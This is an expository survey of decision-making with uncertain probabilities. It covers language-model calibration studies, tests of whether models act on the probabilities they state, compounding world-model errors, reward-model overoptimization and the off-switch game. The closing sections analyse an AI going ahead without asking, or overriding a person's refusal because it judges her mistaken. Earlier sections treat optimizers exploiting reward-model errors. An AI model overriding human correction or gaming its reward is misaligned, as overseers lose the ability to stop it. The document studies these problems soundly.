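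Suppose someone offers to trade tickets that pay 100 if an uninspected pump fails. Under the worst-case rule with an interval from 0 to 0.15, the engineer won't pay anything for a ticket, because the chance of failure might be 0, and she won't sell one for less than 15, because the chance might be 0.15. She uses 0 when a failure would help her and 0.15 when it would hurt her, so her prices don't match any single credence, and the rule replaces expected utility theory. If she instead minimizes her largest regret, she buys below 7.5 and sells above it, as someone with a credence of 0.075 would. She then departs from expected utility theory only when she has three or more options, as with the insurance.

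With a single reference credence, Hansen and Sargent's rule ranks acts in the same order as the expected value of $-e^{-u/\theta}$, so it changes the utilities and keeps the probabilities. With θ = 50, this gives −7.39 for a failure, −1.22 for an inspection and −1 for a pump that runs uninspected. The engineer still uses 0.05, but her threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.035, so she inspects, as if she had become more averse to risk. Unlike ordinary risk aversion, this effect disappears when she knows the chance. In the framework of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, an agent values lotteries with known chances in the usual way, so an engineer who knew that the chance was 0.05 would skip the inspection. With several models, she may use different models to evaluate different acts, and then no single probability and utility function can reproduce all her choices.

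Rothblum and Yona's adjustment is equivalent to correcting the forecast. When a forecast $v$ is below the margin of error α, and α is at most one half, lowering the threshold has the same effect as raising the forecast to $(v + \alpha)/2$ and keeping the old threshold. Under the rule of Kiyani and colleagues, the agent also maximizes expected utility with a corrected forecast, using $q^*(v)$ in place of $v$. If she knows only that her forecasts are correct on average within certain ranges, this correction is the same for every decision. In general, though, the worst case depends on what she stands to gain or lose, so two people with the same forecast and the same test results may have to act on different probabilities.

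## Whether the probabilities of language models can guide action

An engineer can ask a language model how likely her pump is to fail, or let the model decide whether to order an inspection. Either way, she needs to know how far she can trust the model's probability. If the model decides, she also needs to know whether its choice depends on that probability.

### Three numbers called the model's probability

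A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a weight before it picks one. When the engineer asks whether the pump will fail, "the model's probability" could mean the weight on the token "yes", a number the model writes out (such as "5%"), or the share of "yes" answers when she asks the same question many times.

A language model's probability for "yes" can mean the weight it gives the token "yes", the share of its sampled answers that are "yes", or the number it writes when asked for a probability. The weight and the share agree if the model answers immediately and picks tokens in proportion to their weights. They can differ widely if it reasons first. Suppose a model is asked whether something will fail, and 12 out of 100 lines of reasoning conclude that it will. The share is then 0.12, but at the end of one of those 12 the weight on "yes"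 may be 0.99. The written number can differ from both, because the model generates it as text.

Companies often withhold the token probabilities of their commercial models, and repeated sampling takes many runs. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the probability a model states when asked, which anyone can get from any model. Most of the recent evidence concerns these stated probabilities, usually the model's confidence that its own answer is correct.

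### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin $b$, she takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

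Here is the calculation for a model that answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 0.74 | | 0.115 |

The model's average confidence is 0.835, so it is overconfident by 0.095 overall. The expected calibration error (ECE) is higher, at 0.115, because underconfidence in the first bin doesn't cancel overconfidence in the others.

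*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence, in this case 0.74, has an expected calibration error of zero but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, therefore reports both the calibration error and how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

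The ECE can also depend on the choice of bins. In an example adapted from Gopalan and Hu, half the pumps in a store are certain to fail and the other half are certain to run. A model gives the first half a 0.501 probability of failure and the second half 0.499. With ten equal bins, the two forecasts fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.499, but with eleven, both fall in the middle bin and the ECE is zero.

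### How well calibrated the models are

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers but were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from law school admissions, and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

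For one of the six sets, the researchers could work out the true probabilities. They gave a model a person's sex and minimum age, and asked it to guess the age at death and say how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They then calculated the actual probability from US life tables. Five "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem before answering, did much better than six ordinary chat models:

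| | Actual probability of being right | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 |
| Chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 |

The guesses were about equally good, so nearly all the difference was in how well the models judged them. However, some of the chat models were smaller or older, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to reason.

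ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than this.

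That comparison doesn't prove that all five were miscalibrated, because a model that is right half the time and assigns 50% confidence to every answer is calibrated yet scores 0.25. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and no calibrated forecaster can score above 0.25. At least 0.117 of its score must come from miscalibration, which means its confidence was typically off by a third or more.

Larger models scored better than smaller ones from the same family and generation. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was 0.121 at the highest. Since the Brier score also rewards accuracy, some of these gains may come from better answers.

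Researchers used to worry most about training on human preferences, which uses people's ratings of answers to shape the model. Earlier work found that this training distorts the token weights. But *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which models trained this way could state their confidence more reliably than their token weights expressed it. Both findings concern older models. The recent results show that stated numbers can be well calibrated even after a commercial model's full training, though this is far from guaranteed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that developers' reports on new models cover dozens of benchmarks but omit calibration, so users have to rely on outside studies, which usually lag behind the latest releases.

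Users can also correct a model's probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling divides all of the model's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities, which makes the model uniformly more or less confident. Histogram binning groups answers by confidence and replaces the confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct. Both methods adjust probabilities as the manager did in turning an engineer's 0.05 into 0.2, and they need the same kind of record. If a model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a single correction fitted to a mixture of the two may be wrong for both. On the hardest life-expectancy questions, for example, the models stated 34% on average when the true figure was 9.6%.

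Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, shows that correcting a model's probabilities can reverse the best decision. Jev is a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text. Porcedda tested it on propositions whose probabilities he knew, using three output formats. Its average error was 0.08 in one format and 0.24 in another, for the same propositions. A correction reduced the larger error to 0.12, though he fitted it to this dataset and it may do less well elsewhere. In his example, a wrong decision loses 100 and passing the case to a person loses 45. At Jev's raw probability of 0.632, the best choice is to act as if the proposition is true, but at the corrected probability of 0.400, it is to act as if the proposition is false.

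### When a model acts on something else

The studies above all compare the probabilities a model states with outcomes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) instead proposes two tests of whether a stated probability could be the belief behind a model's choices.

The difficulty is that nobody knows a model's utilities. If it states a 0.3 probability of disease and diagnoses the disease anyway, it may simply give great weight to missed cases. Models also vary their choices from run to run. The researchers therefore consider a broad class of agents that roughly maximize expected utility. When such an agent has evidence $x$ and belief $P$ about the unknown state θ, it chooses its probabilities $q$ of taking each act so that

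$$q(x) = \arg\max_{\lambda}\Big\{\sum_a \lambda_a\,\mathbb{E}_{P(\theta \mid x)}[u(a,\theta)] - C(\lambda)\Big\}$$

The agent would always take the best act if not for the term $C$, which can lead it to spread its choices, usually taking better acts more often. The function $C$ and the utilities $u$ can be almost anything.

Even so, the theory has two consequences that researchers can check. First, the stated probability must reflect all the information the agent used to predict the state. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred pumps a 0.05 probability of failing, but inspects only some of them. If the inspected pumps would have failed more often than the rest, the model's choices contain information that the 0.05 leaves out. Second, choices must change with the stated probability. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should shift toward acts that are better if the patient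 is ill. Neither test is enough alone. For example, a model that states random numbers and acts at random would pass the first. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both exactly when some agent of roughly this kind could hold the stated probabilities as its beliefs and make the same choices.

The study used four medical tasks. Two came from real records, on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two from a paediatric expert's models of fever and crying in children. Each task used a sample of 200 cases, each run five times. The probability and the decision were requested in separate conversations so that neither answer could influence the other. The options were to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

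All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure by how much, the researchers trained a separate program to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability, then gave it the model's decision as well. The table shows the percentage by which this reduced its squared error:

| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
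| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15 | 11 | 5 | 30 |

Only half of these reductions are clearly above zero, so many of the failures were small. Rounding may explain some of them. A model that acts on 0.08 in one case and 0.12 in another but writes "10%" both times would fail the test, and Michael and colleagues found that chat models gave round numbers 91% of the time. Every combination still failed after the researchers corrected the stated probabilities to match the frequencies, because a correction can't restore information that the stated probability never contained.

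The models did better on the second test. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six, the evidence was consistent with no movement at some points, and only Llama's choices on the fever task clearly moved the wrong way. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's probability of disease equalled the average of its probabilities given each value of some further fact about the patient. It often didn't, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

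They conclude that the probabilities the strongest models state are imperfect but informative summaries of what those models act on. Passing the tests would not have shown that a model holds the beliefs it states, because a sophisticated enough model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

The results have different implications depending on who makes the decision. If the engineer only reads the model's probability and decides for herself, calibration still protects her, because Simeone's result applies and the plug-in policy is the best use of that probability alone. But she may miss information that the model would have used if she had let it choose.

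If a language model makes the decisions itself, calibrated probabilities do not guarantee a good result. Suppose its stated probabilities match the true chances, 0.02 for the good pumps in the mixed store and 0.38 for the bad ones. Its owner expects it to inspect only the bad pumps and lose an average of 6 per pump. Instead, it skips every pump whose log mentions a recent service, which is half the pumps of each type, and inspects the rest. It then loses an average of 6 on the good pumps and 24 on the bad ones, or 15 overall. Checking its forecasts would not reveal this problem, nor would correcting them fix it, because the model never used the plug-in policy.

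### Calibration for a particular decision

Even a user who makes her own decisions can lose by trusting a forecaster with a small ECE. Gopalan and Hu describe a measure of this loss that Hu and Wu introduced, the calibration decision loss. For a decision with utilities $u$ between 0 and 1, let $\sigma_u(v)$ be the act that is best if the forecast $v$ is correct. The calibration decision loss of a forecaster $p$ is what a user loses by following this rule instead of the best rule σ based on the same forecasts, in whichever decision makes that loss largest:

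$$\text{CDL}(p) = \sup_u\Big\{\max_\sigma \mathbb{E}\big[u(\sigma(p(x)),y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[u(\sigma_u(p(x)),y)\big]\Big\}$$

Two forecasters with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 can differ greatly in calibration decision loss. One always assigns a probability just under 0.5 to events that happen 55% of the time. A user who wins 1 for each correct guess will always guess that the event won't happen. She is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, so she wins 0.10 less per guess on average. The other forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, and each is 0.05 too high. Whatever threshold a user acts on, only about one forecast in twenty falls on the wrong side of it, and her average loss is below 0.003. Calibration decision loss is as hard to estimate from data as the ECE.

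A forecaster can also be accurate for most people and wrong for one group. Suppose a model gives the correct probability of failure for 95 pumps in a hundred, but gives the other five a probability of 0.05 when the true probability is 0.2. Its ECE is at most 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075, yet a customer who owns only pumps like those five gives up 10 on each. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration within each of many overlapping groups, but someone has to choose the groups.

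Decision calibration starts from the user's choices. It came up earlier as a condition under which the plug-in policy is safe. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced it for forecasts with many possible outcomes, where full calibration is rarely feasible. If a pump has ten possible faults and a model states their probabilities in tenths, there are 92,378 possible forecasts, and a full check needs a record for each one. Zhao and colleagues require only that users can correctly predict their losses. Let $f(X)$ be the forecast, $Y$ the real outcome and $\hat Y$ an outcome drawn at random from the forecast. For every loss function ℓ and decision rule δ on a chosen list,

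$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, \delta(f(X)))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(f(X)))\big]$$

Calibrating a model's probabilities for a list of decisions is the same as full calibration if the list covers all possible decisions. If the list covers only decisions with a limited number of acts, the amount of data needed becomes manageable. A method for achieving this kind of calibration improved decisions based on image classifiers, including one for skin lesions. The guarantee doesn't extend to a user whose decision isn't on the list.

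### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments test models on future events, so the answers can't be in the training data. In the year to mid-2025, professional forecasters beat the AI systems in all four quarterly contests that *AI forecasting in 2026* lists, though one of the leads could have been due to chance. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus reported that its professionals were still ahead (Metaculus 2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the best systems had likely matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

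The size of this achievement is disputed. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024. In a pseudonymous forum post, *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) reports that no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market prices that ForecastBench supplies with some of its questions. These rankings are also based on overall accuracy, not calibration alone.

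Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, measured calibration separately. Before each of the 104 matches, four AI systems searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to 100 virtual dollars:

| | ECE | Brier score | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.068 | 0.483 | +3.7% |
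| Grok | 0.097 | 0.471 | +10.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.111 | 0.473 | +8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.116 | 0.471 | −18.1% |
| Betting market | | 0.469 | |

All four were underconfident, since their favourites won more often than predicted. But favourites in general did better in this tournament than the market odds implied. The sample is also too small to rank the four by ECE. Over 104 matches, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who picked the right result two times in three, and whose forecasts were divided evenly among five bins, would have an ECE of about 0.08 by chance.

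The systems chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so their returns differed mainly because they bet differently. Claude tended to bet more when it was less confident. This can be rational, because the value of a bet depends on how its probability compares with the price. But 58% of Claude's bets went against the market's favourite, and those bets lost 24% of the money staked. A bettor who looks for large differences between her probabilities and the market's will often find her own errors, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Luck could also explain much of the loss, since Claude made only 73 bets.

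### Rare events with high stakes

Tournament questions are mostly about events that will be settled within months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are disproportionately those with the shortest time horizons. A decision-maker also needs the probability of an outcome under each of her options. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. How well current systems answer conditional questions is unknown.

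Forecasters have no track record on some events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can be calibrated directly on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and proposes scoring forecasters on AI milestones six to 24 months away. A good record on other subjects may not be enough to make a forecaster reliable on AI. In an experiment the paper cites, run from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. They did so again in the second year, when machine learning researchers had become better calibrated.

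Even when a rare event can recur, its record provides little evidence about the probabilities that matter for decisions. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents a disaster that would lose 5,000, so it is worth taking when the probability of disaster exceeds 0.002. A model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a disaster at each of a hundred plants, but the true chance is 0.005. Skipping the precaution has an expected loss of 25, so an owner who trusts the model loses 15 more per plant, on average, than one who takes the precaution. The model's calibration error is only 0.004, far smaller than any in the studies of language models. If the plants are independent, there is a 61% probability that none of them has a disaster, in which case the measured error would be only 0.001.

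## AI agents that plan with a wrong model

An AI system needs only one probability to decide whether to inspect a pump, but it needs a long chain of them to plan a year of maintenance. It predicts the result of its first action, then predicts the effect of the next action from that predicted result, so errors in earlier predictions carry over into later ones. Researchers call the part of the system that makes these predictions a world model.

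### How errors grow along a plan

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the basic result, the simulation lemma, in 2002. Suppose an agent takes $H$ steps and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the rewards its model predicts, and let $\delta$ be the largest amount of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state. If a pump fails with chance 0.2 and the model gives 0.05, for example, it misplaces 0.15. On the usual form of the lemma, the model's estimate of a plan's total reward is off by at most

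$$\varepsilon H + \delta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

In a plan of $H$ steps, errors about rewards add up, one per step. Errors about what happens next do more damage, because a mistake about the first step can distort the predicted reward at all $H-1$ later steps, a mistake about the second can distort $H-2$, and so on, for a total of $H(H-1)/2$.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this counts some probability more than once. After enough steps, the formula has the model misplacing more probability than there is. They prove a smaller upper limit on the error, which no further argument can improve:

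$$H - (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1-(1-\delta)^H}{\delta}$$

A single pump can reach this limit. Suppose it earns 1 each week it runs and has a 0.01 chance of breaking down permanently at the end of each week, but that chance is 0 in the model.

| Weeks planned | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound, and the actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

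Over ten weeks, an error of one percentage point hardly matters. Over a thousand, the model predicts 1,000 and the pump earns about 100.

Many agents have no fixed last step and instead weight each reward γ times as much as the one before it. The usual bound is then $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. For the same pump with γ = 0.99, this bound is 99. No plan could be worth more than 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr's version gives 49.7.

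All these bounds concern one fixed plan. An agent that picks the plan its model rates highest can lose twice as much, because the model may underrate the best plan and overrate the one it picks.

The error grows more slowly if only the final state earns a reward. For agents that do machine-learning research by simulating each candidate and then evaluating the result, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the error by $H\delta$ plus the error of the evaluation. The error can grow much faster when a model predicts quantities such as positions, and small differences in position grow by a factor $L$ at each step. Errors of up to $e$ per step can then build up to roughly $eL^H/(L-1)$ over $H$ steps, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With $L = 1.1$ and $e = 0.01$, that is 11.7 after fifty steps.

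### Why planning finds the model's mistakes

In a plan chosen at random, the model's overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value tends to select overestimates, so the errors add up. Suppose a plan has twenty steps with ten options at each, every option is actually worth 0, and the model's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimated total for a random plan is typically off by about 4.5 in either direction. For the plan that looks best, the estimate is too high by about 31 on average, because the optimizer's curse adds an average of 1.54 at each step.

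The planner also reaches states where nobody has tested the model. Suppose a maintenance system learned its model from years of pump records in which no operator ran a pump at double speed, and the model wrongly predicts that doing so causes no extra wear. The mistake is harmless as long as people run the pumps, but a planner that searches for the most output per week will find double speed almost at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation and warns that it may get worse the more an agent plans.

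In the simulation lemma, δ has to bound the model's error in every state that the plan might reach. A test on recorded data measures only the average error over states that earlier operators visited, so a good result doesn't guarantee such a bound. The average can be small even when the error at double speed is large.

A common precaution is to look only a few steps ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on nine tasks in which agents planned one to five steps ahead with a model that predicts one step at a time. They did worse as the horizon grew, and on most tasks they did best with one or two steps. A model that predicted whole sequences at once avoided much of this decline. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also recommends that agents regularly correct their predictions against what they observe. According to that paper, such methods help but none eliminates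 the problem.

### What pessimism gains and costs

The worst-case rule of decision theory has a direct counterpart in planning. An agent that has only a fixed set of records considers every model $m$ in the set $M$ that fits them, and picks the plan π that does best under the least favourable one:

$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in M} J(\pi, m)$$

Here $J(\pi,m)$ is the expected total reward of π if $m$ is correct. An agent that maximizes expected utility averages over the models instead. Since exact worst cases are hard to compute, many pessimistic systems train several models and subtract from each predicted reward a penalty proportional to how much the models' predictions differ. The strength of the penalty is adjustable, as in Hansen and Sargent's rule.

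*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit of planning without a penalty for disagreement between models. In its simplest test, an agent chooses a hundred times between two options, but its records cover only one of them, which pays half the time. The models disagree about ten times as much about the unknown option, so a strong enough penalty makes the agent choose the known one every time. Without a penalty, the agent tries the unknown option and stays with it if the results are good. If, for example, that option pays either 80% or 20% of the time and ten tries are enough to tell which, trying it gains an average of 30 payoffs in the first case and loses an average of 3 in the second, compared with staying on the known option.

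On harder tasks with simulated robots, pessimism did better than this example suggests. The table compares average scores for their agent, which has no penalty, with those of the best pessimistic method that used a world model:

| Tasks | No penalty | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping (D4RL) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Running and hopping (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects | 21.1 | 28.1 |
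| Finding a way through a maze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The agent without a penalty set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets, though only 3 of those leads are statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets of poor behaviour, where there was much to gain from trying something else, but on only 3 of the 15 datasets of fairly good behaviour in a narrow range of situations.

Ni and colleagues also tested their own agent with increasingly strong penalties. Its average score on the D4RL running and hopping tasks was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a moderate one and 57.4 with the strongest. A penalty could still make a large difference on a single task, and on one hopping task it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also favours the agent without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the agent's other settings for use without one.

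Even this agent stops simulating when its models disagree more than they ever do on the recorded data. Its simulations still often run for hundreds of steps, and when Ni and colleagues set a stricter limit that cut them short, the average score fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The advice to look only a few steps ahead works badly here because an agent that stops early has to add an estimate of all later rewards, which tends to be too high. With γ = 0.99, that estimate counts at 95% of its value after five steps but only 13% after two hundred. A short horizon therefore reduces the effect of errors in the world model but increases the effect of errors in the estimate of later rewards, and which is worse depends on the system.

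### Errors about the goal

A system can predict the world perfectly and still be wrong about how good the results are. In the simulation lemma, ε is this second kind of error, and its contribution to the bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a similar bound for deterministic worlds, in which an error about rewards is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), regardless of the model's errors in predicting what happens next. But ε is the largest error in any state, and a capable planner will head for a state that looks far better than it is.

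Developers of language models face this problem because they can't write down what makes an answer good. Instead, they train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer, and then optimize the language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of too much optimization. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, but those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

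Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized language model and the original. When the researchers sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true improvement was close to

$$d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the $d$ inside the bracket becomes $\ln d$. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the damage. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not measurably improve the true score at any given distance, so it did little more than stopping early would have done.

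The harm from optimizing against a reward model depends on how often the model makes very large errors. Suppose the true values of the possible answers and the reward model's errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer out of ten has an average true value of 1.09, and the top-scoring answer out of a thousand has 2.29. Searching more answers makes the top score overstate the true value by more, but it still finds better answers. Suppose instead that the errors are heavy-tailed, so that an error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x$ for any $x$ above 1. Among a thousand answers, the largest error will usually be in the hundreds or thousands and far larger than the next largest. The true values, which rarely exceed 3, then have almost no influence on which answer scores highest, so that answer is about as good as one picked at random.

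Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when the errors in its reward are heavy-tailed, a language model can get an arbitrarily high score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no more useful. The usual penalty for moving away from the original therefore gives no protection. The reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied the same problem and showed that choosing the top-scoring answer must eventually give worse results as the number of samples grows. They constructed a pessimistic selection method whose guarantee doesn't weaken as samples are added.

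### Acting or asking

A system with doubts about its model or its goal may be able to ask someone. Suppose acting gains 10 if the act is right and loses 100 if it is wrong. Asking a person costs 0.5 and stops every wrong act. If the system's credence that the act is right is $c$, then

$$EU(\text{act}) = 10c - 100(1-c), \qquad EU(\text{ask}) = 10c - 0.5$$

Asking is better when the credence $c$ is below 0.995. At a credence of 0.999, acting is worth 9.89 and asking 9.49, so the system acts. If the chance of being right is really 0.8, acting is worth −12 and asking 7.5. Acting is therefore worth 19.5 less than asking, though the system calculated that it was worth 0.4 more.

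The person may also make mistakes. Let $e$ be the probability that she gives the wrong answer, either blocking a right act or approving a wrong one. Asking is then worth

$$10c(1-e) - 100(1-c)e - 0.5$$

The system can also do nothing, which is worth 0. The table shows the credences at which asking is the best of the three options, and what asking is worth if the chance of being right is 0.8:

| Person's error rate | Credences at which the system asks | Value of asking at a chance of 0.8 |
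|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 to 0.995 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 to 0.990 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 to 0.984 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 to 0.970 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | None | −6.5 |

At a chance of 0.8, even having someone who answers by tossing a coin is better than having no one, because she stops half the wrong acts. This raises the result from −12 to −6.5, though doing nothing would be better than either.

### The off-switch game

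Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this choice for a robot whose aim is to maximize a person's utility, though it is unsure what she values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Let $U$ be the utility of the act for her, with 0 for switching off. If asking is free and she approves exactly when $U$ is at least 0, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

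$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act might be good and might be bad. In the earlier example it equals the smaller of $10c$ and $100(1-c)$, which is 0.1 at a credence of 0.999. The robot therefore has a reason to wait even when it is nearly certain, but a loss of 0.5 outweighs that reason.

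When the person is fallible, uncertainty has to do more work. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she lets the act go ahead. If the robot's credences about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{she overrules it})$$

The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled its best guess at random. The other term measures what it can learn from her, which depends on how unsure it is (σ) and on how sharply her approval rises with the value of the act. As σ shrinks to zero, the robot has nothing left to learn from her, so any risk of a mistaken refusal is enough to make it act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, for example when a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let him switch it off.

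Such results don't require a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add a learning step in which the person first reports which options she prefers and the robot estimates her utilities from these reports. If she is fallible and the robot has no uncertainty, deferring is never its best choice. If sending messages also reduces the payoff, this holds even when she never errs.

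In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot learned about a person's utilities from thirty noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utilities never deferred to her. Three others kept track of their uncertainty, using methods of differing accuracy. All three deferred in some cases, and they made similar decisions. A rough estimate of its own uncertainty therefore seems much better for a robot than none, at least when its assumptions about the person are as accurate as they were here.

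Benavoli and colleagues also argue that a robot can underestimate how reliable a person is. She may be unable to rank two options because each is better in a different respect. If the robot makes her choose anyway, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot will treat the inconsistency as error and defer to her less. They recommend letting people answer that neither option is better. Developers usually don't offer this answer when they collect preferences to train language models.

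### When the robot's prior is wrong

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) objects that the argument for deferring depends on assumptions that real systems may not meet. One is that the robot always values information. Under some decision theories that allow for wrong probabilities, an agent can prefer not to learn something, as the engineer did when she preferred not to look at the lamp. Under expected utility theory, agents are guaranteed to value information only if they are certain they will conditionalize correctly on what they learn. Exact conditionalization is too hard to compute in general, and a sophisticated machine would know that its own updating might fail.

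Another assumption is that the person's answer reveals what she wants. In Neth's example, a robot, Rob, can book a hotel for Alice and considers every utility from −10 to 90 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40. If Alice's answer is always correct, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability $e$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41e$, so Rob books without asking if $e$ is above about 1.2%. People misreport their preferences, and deceive themselves about them, often enough to make such an error rate realistic.

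Neth accepts that Rob should at least want to hear Alice's answer, but distinguishes hearing an answer from being bound by it. If $e$ is 2% and Rob can still choose after hearing the answer, it will book whatever Alice tells it.

The same thing happens in the calculation about acting and asking, where a wrong prior makes it dangerous. Suppose the person errs 5% of the time and refuses. A system that began with a credence of 0.999 that the action is good still has a credence of 0.981 after the refusal. It concludes that she has probably made a mistake and expects to gain 7.9 by going ahead. If the chance was 0.8 to begin with, the refusal should have lowered it to 0.17, and going ahead loses an expected 81. The system has conditionalized correctly in both cases, but with the wrong prior it takes the refusal as evidence that the person is mistaken, just as AIXI with a dogmatic prior can dismiss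 anything it might learn.

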